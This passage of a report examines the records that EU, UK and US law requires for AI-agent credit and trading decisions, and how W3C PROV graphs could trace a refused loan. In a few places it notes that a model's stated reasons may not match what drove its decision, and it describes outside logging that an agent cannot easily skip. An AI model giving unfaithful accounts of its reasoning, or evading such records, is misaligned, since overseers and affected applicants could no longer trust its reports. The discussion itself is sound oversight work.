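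An agent, by contrast, might read a different document or skip a check on the next application. The procedure it applied to this applicant consists of the steps it took on 3 March, which an archive of policies would not show. The lender needs a record of those steps to write a truthful explanation, even though the explanation should be short and leave most of them out.

The GDPR complicates this by requiring controllers to keep personal data accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The lender was right to replace 2,150 with 2,400 in the customer file. But 2,150 is still an accurate record of the figure the agent used, so the lender has to store the two separately. The limits on how long it may keep personal data apply to both.

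Missing records also leave the controller exposed if a dispute reaches a regulator. Under Article 5(2), it must be able to demonstrate that it complied with the GDPR's principles, including transparency, as the CJEU repeated in SCHUFA. The trade secret procedure also depends on the controller having something to hand over. The breach would be the failure to give a truthful explanation, not the missing log itself, and a lender might go for years without being asked for an explanation.

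### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One amendment would clarify that a fully automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The CJEU had read Article 22 in SCHUFA as such a prohibition, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

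The EU's governments seemed reluctant. In February, they began discussing a new draft, the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In March, EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. That draft was a step in the governments' own negotiations, and a final law would also need the European Parliament's agreement.

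The Commission's amendment concerns when a lender may automate a refusal. It would not by itself change what the lender has to explain afterwards, so it matters less for record-keeping than the debate over it might suggest. If it led to more automated refusals, more people would be entitled to ask for an explanation.

In a claim before the Dutch courts, the foundation WIE International alleges that Uber makes a prohibited automated decision whenever its software sets a driver's pay for a ride or chooses which driver gets the ride. If the courts agree, a single driver could have thousands of such decisions to ask about.

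The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally allow significant automated decisions but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. The controller must still give people information about the decisions it has made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so a UK lender would need much the same evidence about its loan officer.

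### The answer the applicant is owed

Assume that the officer's part was only symbolic, so that Article 22 applies, and that the applicant has asked for her data and an explanation. An adequate answer could be quite short:

> On 3 March 2028 our software recommended refusing your application for 12,000 euros. A loan officer confirmed this after looking at [what the officer saw]. The software used a monthly income of 2,150 euros, which we got from an income-checking service, and monthly debt payments of 925 euros. The payments came to 43.0% of your income, and our limit that day was 40%. With the same payments, you would have been within the limit on an income of 2,312.50 euros or more. A week later we received a correction that raised your income to 2,400 euros. On that income, your payments come to 38.5%, which is within the limit we applied. The software also received a score of 612 from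 a credit bureau. The score [did or did not] count against you, because [reason]. You can give us your point of view and contest the refusal. If you ask, an employee with the authority to change the decision will review it.

The applicant can use this to point to the wrong income figure, ask the income service where it came from, and ask the bureau about the score.

The lender can fill the first gap only if it recorded what was on the officer's screen. The second gap is harder to fill, since even a complete log may not show how the model weighed the score. The lender could admit that it doesn't know, but that would be risky, given what the CJEU said about complexity. It would be safer to prevent this gap when designing the system, either by applying the cap in ordinary code before the agent receives the file or by withholding the score from the agent.

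## What financial regulation requires to be kept

The AI Act and the GDPR mostly let companies decide what a record of a decision contains. Financial regulators are more specific, and in securities trading they prescribe records field by field. But the trading rules exist mainly to catch market abuse, the US lending rules to prevent discrimination, and the guidance on models to stop banks from losing money on bad estimates. None of these regimes requires everything needed to reconstruct the refused loan.

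### Who or what decided to trade

The EU's trading rules come from a directive, MiFID II, and a regulation, MiFIR. Most of the detail is in regulatory technical standards (RTS), which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts and the Commission adopts.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, governs the report that an investment firm sends to its regulator by the end of the working day after a trade. The report must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision because, according to the recitals, that person or algorithm may be responsible for market abuse.

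Under Article 8, field 57 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, for example by choosing the trading venue. The UK kept Article 8 after leaving the EU, and it now appears in the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*. A firm must give each algorithm its own code and never reuse that code for another algorithm. An investigator who finds one suspicious trade can therefore look up every other trade reported under the same code.

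These fields suit an agent less well because each holds only one identity. If an agent proposes a trade and a trader approves it, the firm has to pick one of them. For execution, RTS 22 requires the firm to determine who was primarily responsible, using criteria it has set in advance. A similar field for the refused loan would contain either the agent's code or the loan officer's number, but would not show how much the officer contributed. Uber and its drivers are still arguing about that kind of human contribution.

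Field 57 also covers only decisions that the firm makes for itself or under a client's discretionary mandate. If a customer's own agent decides to buy shares through a broker, the report does not identify the agent.

The first chapter of RTS 6 requires a firm to record when it made each material change to its trading software, who made the change, who approved it and what the change was. Combined with the code in field 57, this record can show which version of an algorithm placed an order. If the algorithm is conventional, an investigator who also has the market data could probably run that version again and get the same order.

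An agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions, the documents it retrieves and the language model inside it. A rewritten instruction should probably count as a material change to the software. It is less clear how to treat a language model update that an outside supplier makes without telling the firm, because the firm can't record a change it doesn't know about.

RTS 6 is stricter about high-frequency trading, in which software sends large numbers of orders at very high speed. Its last chapter requires firms that trade this way to record each order in a set format immediately after submission and keep the record for five years. ESMA applies that format only when a firm trades algorithmically for its own account, on a trading venue and in liquid instruments. Language models usually take seconds to respond, so few agents are likely to count as high-frequency traders.

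Exchanges and other trading venues keep the fullest records. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2016), known as RTS 24, requires them to record every placement, modification, cancellation, rejection and execution of an order, along with the person or algorithm responsible for it. Every order, including a rejected one, has an identification code. MiFIR requires venues and investment firms to keep their order records for five years.

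One stated aim of RTS 24 is to let regulators reconstruct the order book, the queue of orders waiting to trade. This is about as close as EU law comes to requiring companies to make past events reconstructable, but it covers only market events. The venue's record shows where an order stood in the queue and what happened to it, but not what the trader or agent had read before sending it. If the firm's own checks blocked an order, it never reached the venue and isn't in the venue's record.

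### Putting events in order

To investigate trading across several firms, a regulator has to know which event came first, so the firms' clocks must agree. RTS 25 used to set the required accuracy. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1155* (2025) replaced it from 2 March 2026. The limits, which are in the *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), are relative to Coordinated Universal Time (UTC):

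| Activity | Maximum divergence from UTC | Timestamp precision |
|---|---|---|
| Firms: high-frequency algorithmic trading | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Firms: voice trading, negotiated trades, and quote requests that need a human response | 1 second | 1 second |
| Venues: electronic systems that respond within 1 millisecond | 100 microseconds | 0.1 microseconds |
| Venues: slower electronic systems | 1 millisecond | 1 millisecond |

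The accuracy of the clock matters more here than the precision of the timestamp. If two high-frequency firms' clocks are each off by the full 100 microseconds in opposite directions, they differ by 200 microseconds. An order timestamped 150 microseconds before the other firm's may then have actually come second. The order of events is certain only when the timestamps are more than about 200 microseconds apart, or about two seconds apart under the one-second limit. Within a single venue the problem is easier, because RTS 24 also requires a sequence number for each event.

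Venues and trading firms must also be able to identify exactly where in their systems they apply a timestamp, and show that this point stays the same. A similar rule could help lenders, because a log entry such as "income received, 10:04" might mean the time when the income service sent the figure, when the lender's server received it, or when the agent passed it to the language model.

RTS 25 set a limit of one millisecond for trading activity outside its other categories. The new table has no such row for firms. A firm that trades electronically at ordinary speed must still synchronise its clocks with UTC, but the regulation doesn't appear to specify how closely. Many trading agents would fall into this category. The venue will still timestamp their orders accurately, so the missing limit affects only the steps inside the firm, where an agent does most of its work.

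Clock accuracy is unlikely to decide a dispute about a loan. The corrected income figure arrived a week after the refusal, so even imprecise timestamps would show which came first.

The reporting rules are under review. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting* (2025) proposes no changes to RTS 22 or RTS 24, because ESMA wanted to review several overlapping reporting regimes together. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) recommends replacing those regimes with a single framework in the long term. In the meantime, regulators would stop prioritising errors in a few optional fields, such as the option type and the short-selling indicator. Field 57 isn't among them. Firms would normally have to correct old reports going back three years instead of five, but would still have to keep records for five years. ESMA has not yet decided which fields the single framework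 would contain.

### How US brokers may store records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the form of brokers' records as well as their content. Its Rule 17a-4 used to require brokers to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could rewrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC amended the rule to also allow systems that permit changes, as long as a complete, time-stamped audit trail records every modification and deletion and, where applicable, who made it. The broker must be able to use the trail to re-create the original record.

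If the lender that refused the loan had stored its customer data this way, the audit trail would have kept both figures after the correction from 2,150 to 2,400 euros, and an employee could have recovered the first one in November. (Event sourcing achieves something similar.) The employee would still need a link between that figure and the agent's run, because an audit trail of a customer file doesn't show who or what read it.

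Rule 17a-4 also protects only the records that a broker has to keep. These include a memorandum of each customer order, kept for three years, that records its terms, the account and the times of receipt and entry. The SEC's list has no item for the material a language model read before it recommended a trade. Brokers must also keep their business communications for three years, which would cover a message that an AI agent sends to a customer. It is less clear whether this requirement covers the agent's internal instructions and intermediate outputs.

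### The reasons for refusing a loan

If the lender were American, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and its implementing rule, Regulation B, would apply. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. A statement that the applicant failed to meet internal standards or reach a qualifying score is not specific enough.

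The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that the lender may not leave out a principal one. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. If only the 40% cap mattered, the notice could therefore be very short:

> We have refused your application of 3 March 2028. The principal reason is excessive obligations in relation to income.

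The phrase "excessive obligations in relation to income" comes from Regulation B's sample form. The notice is specific enough for the regulation, but much less useful than the answer the applicant might get under the GDPR. It gives neither the income figure nor the cap, so she can't see that the lender used the wrong income.

Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, partly makes up for this. A lender that refuses credit partly because of a consumer report must name the agency that supplied it and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy and dispute errors. If the income-checking service counts as such an agency, the applicant could request its report and find the 2,150 euros there.

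The notice would be harder to write if the score of 612 also counted. The lender would then have to name the main factors behind the score, such as late payments, and would need to get them from the bureau. If the agent didn't use the score, those factors don't belong in the notice. The lender therefore has to know whether the score affected the decision, which is the same gap it faces under the GDPR. Asking the agent for its reasons might not fill that gap, since the reasons a model states may differ from the ones that produced its decision.

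Regulation B also requires a lender to keep, for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, the application, the notice and any other written or recorded information it used to evaluate the application. If the lender sent the notice on the day of the refusal, it would have to keep these records until 3 April 2030. If a computer makes the decision using only the data entered, the commentary allows the lender to keep just that data. Either way, the lender should still have the 2,150 euro figure in November. It is less clear whether the policy version counts as information used to evaluate an application, and the rule doesn't mention an agent's intermediate steps.

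The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, issued two circulars applying these rules to algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered credit decisions based on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault's summary, a lender can't excuse noncompliance by saying its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. Circular 2023-03 warned lenders not to tick a reason on the sample form unless it accurately reflected the real one.

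The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. This matters for enforcement because lenders no longer have a formal statement from the regulator that opacity is no defence. The withdrawal doesn't change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary, none of which makes an exception for models that nobody can explain. A lender that relied on it to give vague reasons would be taking a considerable risk, since applicants can sue under the Act themselves.

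The European lender is also subject to the revised Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It requires lenders to document and keep the information on income, expenses and other financial circumstances that they use to assess creditworthiness. When the assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review. The directive gives the applicant a stronger argument than Article 12 of the AI Act does that the lender should still have a record of the 2,150 euros. But it sets no retention period for that information, and it doesn't mention policy versions or an agent's steps.

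### Oversight of models

Bank supervisors want to know whether a model works, which is a different question from why a particular person was refused. For fifteen years, the main US guidance on model risk was SR 11-7, issued in 2011. In it, supervisors asked banks to document each model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it operated, its limitations and its key assumptions.

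The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, is shorter and looser, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act on violations of law or unsafe practices. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the agencies also rescinded a 1997 bulletin on how to examine credit scoring models.

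In a case like the refused loan, SR 26-2 covers only the bureau's score, assuming that a conventional statistical model produced it. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method based on statistical, economic or financial theory. Simple arithmetic and fixed rules don't count, so the guidance doesn't cover the debt ratio or the 40% cap. A footnote also excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are "novel and rapidly evolving", which rules out the agent too.

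The exclusion is defensible. Supervisors developed these principles for models that turn data into estimates, which a bank can test against later outcomes. An agent that reads documents and calls other software doesn't fit them well, and premature guidance could lock in the wrong controls. In the footnote, supervisors also tell banks to apply their general risk management to any tool outside the guidance. But the guidance contains nothing specific about an agent's records.

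Including agents still wouldn't have helped the applicant much, because a bank could follow all of the guidance without storing the inputs to a single decision. The guidance describes a model inventory, and documentation that supports continuity and tracks recommendations, responses and exceptions. The section on outside suppliers says that a bank may never receive a supplier's code, data or methodology. It suggests that the bank learn how the product works and monitor its accuracy, which might eventually reveal that an income service is often wrong.

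In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, published principles on risk data known as BCBS 239. They require the largest banks to produce accurate and complete figures on their total risks, quickly and with little manual work. To do this, a bank has to be able to trace a figure in a risk report back to its sources. In its 2024 guide on the subject, the European Central Bank asks for lineage down to individual data attributes. In 2023 the Committee reported that only two of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles.

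BCBS 239 would give a refused applicant little help, even if the bank complied perfectly. A refused loan adds nothing to the totals that the principles cover, because the bank never lent the money. A bank could therefore have excellent data lineage for every loan on its books and none for the applications it refused. It might use the same tools for refusals, but the principles give it no particular reason to.

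### What supervisors have told firms about agents

US bank regulators plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including generative and agentic AI, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance*. A request for information only gathers views, so any rules on agents' records would come later.

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has given the most practical advice. In the section on AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warns that an agent's multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, and suggests that firms consider how to track agents' actions and decisions. For generative AI in general, the report mentions storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. The report creates no new legal duties, but brokers tend to read it as a guide to what examiners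 will ask about.

This short list would capture more of the refused loan than most of the binding rules would. An agent adds the results of its searches and tool calls to the language model's prompt. A complete log of prompts would therefore contain both the income figure of 2,150 euros and the 40% cap from policy version 7, while a log of only the instructions that a person typed would contain neither.

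In November 2025 the European Banking Authority (EBA) published a comparison of the AI Act and existing banking law, with a focus on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. Under its 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that use automated credit models should already make the inputs and outputs traceable and auditable. This principle would cover the loan agent, but the guidelines don't list the fields to record.

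### AI Act logs in a bank's files

The AI Act requires financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance to keep the logs of their high-risk AI systems as part of the documentation they already keep under EU financial services law. This applies to institutions that provide the systems (Article 19(2)) and those that deploy them (Article 26(6)). If the lender is a bank, the agent's log therefore belongs with its other credit records, and the bank can't safely assume that it may delete the log after six months.

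The two articles specify where the log must be kept but add no requirements for its contents, so a bank could preserve a sparse log in full and still be unable to explain the refusal.

Financial law fills that gap unevenly. It prescribes detailed fields for trading, but Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list trading, so a trading agent usually won't need to keep a log under the Act. Annex III does list credit scoring, but EU credit law has nothing like the field-by-field tables that RTS 22 sets out for trading. The Consumer Credit Directive covers the applicant's income and debts, and the EBA's guidelines call for traceability in general terms. Lenders decide for themselves whether to record anything else, such as the policy version and what the loan officer saw.

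## Recording a decision as a graph of its origins: W3C PROV

A lender that has to choose how to record its decisions could use PROV, the provenance format that the W3C published in April 2013. Luc Moreau, who co-edited the standard, Trung Dong Huynh and their colleagues have applied it to automated decisions for years. In their view, a good explanation of a decision starts from a graph of what it came from, which steps produced it and who was responsible for each one. The graph stores which input fed which step, so a program can start at the refusal and follow the connections back to the income service. An ordinary log might contain the same facts, but in time order, so the reader has to work out the connections.

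A common format could also help when a decision uses data from another company. If the income service recorded in PROV how it arrived at 2,150 euros and was willing to share that graph, the lender could join it to its own, provided both used the same identifier for the figure.

According to Dublin Core's catalogue entry *PROV*, the PROV family has twelve documents. Four are Recommendations, W3C's name for its finished standards. PROV-DM defines the data model, PROV-O expresses it as a formal vocabulary for linked data, PROV-N is a human-readable notation, and PROV-CONSTRAINTS sets rules for consistency.

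### Entities, activities and PROV agents

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or an income figure. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. A PROV agent is anything that bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another PROV agent, so the term covers the loan agent, the loan officer, the lender and the income service.

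An entity has some fixed aspects, but an applicant's income changes, so PROV treats the figures of 2,150 and 2,400 euros as two entities. The correction creates the second entity, which PROV records as a revision of the first. The lender's database instead overwrote the old figure.

PROV-DM has seven core relations between these types. Two of them are shortcuts: "wasInformedBy" links two activities without naming the entity that passed between them, and "wasAttributedTo" links an entity to a PROV agent without naming the activity. The loan example uses the other five:

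| Relation | What it links | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| used | an activity to an entity it took in | the assessment used the income figure |
| wasGeneratedBy | an entity to the activity that produced it | the recommendation came out of the assessment |
| wasDerivedFrom | an entity to an earlier entity that affected it | the refusal rests on the recommendation |
| wasAssociatedWith | an activity to a PROV agent with a role in it | the officer carried out the confirmation |
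| actedOnBehalfOf | a PROV agent to the one it represented | the officer acted for the lender |

PROV records what an activity used ("used") separately from what its output was derived from ("wasDerivedFrom"). W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never puts it on the canvas. The painting activity used the paint, but the picture doesn't derive from it. PROV sets no test for when a derivation exists, so whoever writes the record has to decide.

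### The refusal in twelve statements

In PROV-N, the core of the refusal could look like this:

```
entity(income1, [ex:eurosPerMonth="2150"])
used(assessment, income1)
used(assessment, policy7)
used(assessment, score1)
wasGeneratedBy(recommendation, assessment)
wasDerivedFrom(recommendation, income1)
wasAssociatedWith(assessment, loanAgent)
used(confirmation, recommendation)
wasGeneratedBy(refusal, confirmation)
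wasDerivedFrom(refusal, recommendation)
wasAssociatedWith(confirmation, officer)
actedOnBehalfOf(officer, lender)
```

A complete record would add the debt payments, the text of the policy, the times and the sources of the outside data.

To find out which income figure the agent used, an employee starts at the refusal, follows "wasDerivedFrom" to the recommendation, and follows it again to `income1`, which holds the value 2,150. The query gives the same answer in November as in March because the correction adds a new entity, `income2`, and no statement connects the assessment to it.

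To find out who confirmed the refusal, the employee follows "wasGeneratedBy" from the refusal to the confirmation, and then "wasAssociatedWith" from the confirmation to the officer. A further relation links the officer to the lender.

The lender knows that the agent received the score of 612, so it can record "used". It doesn't know whether the score affected the recommendation, so it should leave out "wasDerivedFrom". It can record "wasDerivedFrom" for the income, because the recommendation cites a ratio of 43.0%, which is 925 divided by 2,150. PROV can't show what happened inside the language model, but it lets the lender record that the model received an input without claiming that the input affected the result. A format with a single list of "inputs" wouldn't distinguish the score from the income in this way.

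The second query is also limited, because PROV can name both the loan agent and the officer, unlike the single decision-maker field in EU trade reports, but doesn't measure how much each contributed. In W3C's example of delegation, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model doesn't specify "who bears responsibility and to what degree". If the officer's screen showed the income and the policy, the lender could add two more "used" statements to the confirmation. These would be better evidence of a real review than a name, although the officer might still have ignored the screen.

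### What the ordering rules catch

PROV-CONSTRAINTS defines when a graph describes a possible history. The main rules, which De Nies (2013) sets out in *Constraints of the PROV Data Model*, are quite intuitive:

- An activity can use an entity only after some activity has generated it.
- Every use and every generation falls between the start and end of the activity concerned.
- A derived entity is newer than the entity it derives from.

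To check a graph, a program converts each rule into an arrow from an earlier event to a later one and looks for loops. Some arrows allow the two events to be simultaneous. A loop is impossible if it contains any arrow that doesn't, because an event would have to precede itself.

Suppose an employee who reconstructs the case in November wrongly records that the recommendation derived from `income2`, the corrected figure, and the graph also records that the refusal prompted the correction. The graph would then place the refusal before the correction that produced `income2`, `income2` before the recommendation, and the recommendation before the refusal. The program would reject the graph because the refusal cannot come before itself.

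Without the link from the refusal to the correction, the false graph would pass validation, even if its timestamps put `income2` a week after the recommendation. The rules disregard clock times because PROV graphs can combine records from several systems whose clocks disagree. A program may flag the suspicious dates, but it may not declare the graph invalid because of them.

The check is also optional, though PROV recommends it. Free tools can run it, including ProvValidator, an online service by Moreau, Huynh and Michaelides. A lender should run the check, but passing it shows only that the graph is consistent, and a made-up history can be consistent too.

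### A loan study with the UK regulator

*Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2020) describes the most relevant test of PROV, a three-month project with the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The researchers built a fictitious lender whose machine-learning model estimates the probability that a borrower will default. The software rejects an application if the probability is above 50%, approves it at 20% or less, and sends the rest to a simulated loan officer.

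Code added to every step of this pipeline wrote PROV statements as the pipeline ran. In one published graph, an applicant asks to borrow 35,000 and the model estimates a 35.4% probability of default. The graph links the software's recommendation to the application, the credit history and the credit score, and links each of these to the party that supplied it. It also identifies the trained model and the computer that ran it.

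The researchers then held two workshops with ICO experts to decide what the graph should help explain. They listed questions that people might ask about a loan decision, grouped them, and noted for each group who would ask and which legal duty the answer would help meet. They wrote sample answers and used them to identify the data each one required. This produced thirteen categories, eight about an applicant's concerns (such as where the data came from) and five about the lender's (such as who chose the data). The "automation" category, for example, covers whether a human took part in the decision, which helps determine whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies.

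To generate an answer, the system first runs a query that extracts the relevant part of the graph by looking for labels that the pipeline attached, such as "human-led activity". It then fills the values into a template, and a program turns the result into sentences using fixed grammatical rules. The sample answer on automation names the officer who reviewed the recommendation and lists the documents behind the decision.

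The demonstrator could answer questions in eight of the thirteen categories, in real time. The researchers left out the three categories on fairness and bias because those terms have no agreed definitions, and two others because answering them required records of meetings and reviews outside the software. The project is evidence that a program can write explanations from a PROV graph, but it did not test whether applicants understood or accepted them.

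Huynh and colleagues acknowledge two further gaps, which also affect the refused loan. The graph doesn't show whether a human's involvement was meaningful. "Human-led" is a label that a programmer chose in advance, and it would have done little to help Uber in the Amsterdam court. Huynh and colleagues also call their evidence of data use "syntactic", because it shows that the model received a piece of data but not that the data affected the decision.

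A third gap is that the published graph doesn't record why the officer rejected the loan after the software recommended approving it for 35,000. It does record the officer's number, the documents and the review policy. The officer was simulated and had no motive to record, but a real graph with the same structure would have the same gap, because PROV has no class for motives. The closest class is a plan, the set of steps that somebody intended to follow, and the graph represents the review policy as one. The policy could show how officers should review applications, but not why the officer rejected this one.

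### From ordinary logs to explanations

The usual reply to this objection is that PROV lets anyone add their own attributes, as the follow-up project, PLEAD, did. Moreau, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues present the graph of a refused credit card application in *Provenance-driven and Legally-grounded Explanations for Automated Decisions*. The fictitious applicant has a credit score of 657 against a threshold of 739, and both the recommendation and the decision carry the attribute "reason: low credit score". This works well when a program compares two numbers, because the comparison is the reason. A lender could do the same for its 40% cap if ordinary code applied it. With a language model, the attribute would hold only the explanation the model generated.

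PLEAD also removes the need to rewrite the pipeline so that every step produces PROV. The ICO project did this, but few companies would want to do it to a working system. In the method that Huynh and colleagues published in 2022, the application only sends its ordinary data to a separate explanation service, which stores it. When somebody asks for an explanation, the service builds the graph by putting the stored values into a prepared pattern. Most refusals never lead to a complaint, so the service would never have to build most of the graphs. The lender can also add a new kind of explanation without changing the decision software, as long as the log contains the necessary data.

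That condition raises another common criticism of PROV, that it doesn't specify how much detail to record. A graph with a single statement attributing the refusal to the lender would be valid PROV but almost useless. PLEAD addresses this by starting with the explanations. Lawyers and other experts list what each one must contain, and engineers then make sure that the log and the pattern include it. This is much better than logging whatever is convenient, but the experts still have to guess what applicants will ask.

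The experts also have to ask for enough detail. One of the sample sentences tells a refused credit card applicant that an automated system took into account her application and a score from a credit agency. This is true, but like the US refusal notice, the sentence contains no figures, so it would not reveal the wrong income even though the graph behind it held the value 2,150.

The PLEAD team chose not to use generative AI to write the text because explanations that serve a legal duty must be precise and not misleading. Preparing a sentence took as little as two hours of development. The team simulated both scenarios (the credit card and the allocation of school places) because its partners couldn't share personal data. The 2022 paper does not evaluate the explanations, which was left to a separate phase.

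According to King's College London's *Cracking the black box*, the ICO presents the approach as an example in its guidance on explaining AI decisions. The public demonstrator was still producing credit card graphs in May 2026, but none of this work shows a lender using PROV for real refusals.

### Adding the GDPR's vocabulary

*A Provenance Model for the European Union General Data Protection Regulation*, by Ujcich, Bates and Sanders, extends PROV to cover the legal side of data processing. It divides PROV agents into data subjects, controllers, processors and supervisory authorities. It also adds an activity called "Justify", which represents the legal ground for using personal data and has a start and an end.

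Their example is a shop customer who agrees to marketing and later withdraws her consent. The withdrawal ends the "Justify" activity. A query can then list every use of her address and check whether each one happened while the consent was in force. The same model would let the lender show that it had a legal ground for fetching the applicant's income. The model records a corrected figure as derived from the old one, so the correction wouldn't erase the evidence.

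GDPRov, an earlier vocabulary, describes both how personal data should be processed and how it was processed, so the two can be compared (ADAPT Centre, *The GDPR Provenance ontology*, 2017). Ujcich and colleagues avoided this design because it requires a controller to specify its workflow in advance. Their concern is reasonable for an agent, which chooses its steps as it goes.

Neither extension helps explain the refusal. They deal with whether the lender was allowed to use the income figure, but the applicant's complaint is that the figure was wrong. Ujcich and colleagues also point out that collecting provenance raises its own privacy problems, since a graph of everything done with a person's data is itself revealing.

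### Extending PROV to agents

PROV is older than today's agents, but its relations fit them well. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats each tool call as an activity that uses earlier entities and generates a new one, its output. If one agent delegates a task to another, a chain of "actedOnBehalfOf" statements leads back to a human. In the loan case, the lender could see that a second agent had fetched the income figure and on whose instructions it acted.

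The best-known extension is PROV-AGENT, which Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) developed at Oak Ridge and Argonne, two US national laboratories. It adds these classes:

| Class | What it represents |
|---|---|
| AIAgent | the agent, as a kind of PROV agent |
| AgentTool | one execution of a tool |
| AIModelInvocation | one call to a model |
| Prompt | the text sent to the model in that call |
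| ResponseData | what the model returned |
| AIModel | the model's name, provider and settings, such as temperature (how much randomness it uses) |

For the refused loan, the important addition is the Prompt, which would contain the income figure and the policy text exactly as the language model received them. The graph would link the Prompt to the model that processed it and to the response containing the recommendation. The officer's confirmation would be an ordinary PROV activity.

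To capture all this, programmers put a one-line marker above each tool's code to save the tool's inputs and outputs, and they send model calls through a wrapper that saves the prompt, the response and the model's details.

Souza and colleagues tried the system on a workflow that imitates a metal 3D printer. A physics model scores several ways of printing the next layer, and an agent picks one. Each choice affects later layers, so a mistake can spread. The researchers describe five queries, including tracing a decision back to the first sensor reading, retrieving the prompt behind a surprising choice, and finding everything that a faulty decision affected. If the income service sent wrong figures for a whole day, the lender could use the last query to look for every other applicant whose recommendation derived from them.

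The preliminary evaluation shows that the graph supports these queries, but it reports no figures for speed or storage and doesn't compare the graph with an ordinary log. The first version also recorded only the agent's name and identifier. The model can also record the version of the agent's tools and configuration, but a lender would have to add that information.

### The cost of capturing everything

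There is little evidence on whether recording provenance slows agents down, as critics often say it does for systems in general. A related system, described in *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025), keeps the burden low by buffering messages and sending them in batches to a database elsewhere. *Proof of Execution* (2026) reports measurements for a different tool, which also checks an agent's permissions. The tool added about 2.7 milliseconds per execution, an increase of 65.9% for a trivial task and 4.4% for a batch of 50 parallel tasks. The test ran on one machine and didn't include language models with long inputs. Still, a few milliseconds would hardly matter for a loan agent whose model takes seconds to respond.

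Size is a more serious problem. An agent that makes dozens of calls and searches thousands of documents produces a large graph, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that such graphs are slow to query. The delay matters most for a system that consults the graph before allowing each action, and less for an employee investigating a complaint, who can wait a minute. The proposed remedies are to compress the graph while preserving its causal structure, and to record full detail only for high-risk actions. Under the second remedy, a loan refusal should be recorded in full.

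The hardest objection to answer is that PROV needs instrumentation everywhere. If a programmer forgets to mark the income-checking tool, PROV-AGENT won't record its execution, and the income figure will be recorded only if it also appears in a prompt. Software that the agent calls at another company can't be instrumented at all.

Some developers avoid relying on markers by watching the agent from outside. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant, takes "the record out of the agent's hands entirely" and observes what the agent does to files. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks processes and files from the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent can't easily skip this kind of recording. But a kernel record could show only that the agent's process opened the file with policy version 7, not that the agent applied the 40% cap. A record of files might also miss the income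 figure completely, because it arrived over a network. A careful lender would probably want both markers and outside recording, much as Singh and colleagues expected in 2018.

### Reasons, evidence and responsibility

Several papers from 2026 argue that agents need richer provenance than standard PROV can express. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys 71 works and defines nine relations that a record of an agent's run should distinguish. Seven have at least a rough equivalent in PROV. The other two, "support" and "contradict", have none, because PROV records how things came about and doesn't compare their contents. Suppose the applicant had written an income of 2,400 euros on her form. A PROV graph would show that the agent used both the form and the service's figure of 2,150, but PROV has no standard way to record that the two figures conflict.

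Wang and colleagues also distinguish the links in a graph by where they came from. The software can log some links directly, such as the fact that a tool returned a certain value. A person or another model infers others afterwards. The weakest are those the agent itself declares, for example by citing a document as its reason. This matters for the loan because PROV-AGENT's query for "the reasoning behind the decision" retrieves the model's response. If the model wrote that the refusal was due to the 43.0% ratio, the log proves only that it wrote this. A lender should label such links as declared before relying on them in a letter to the applicant.

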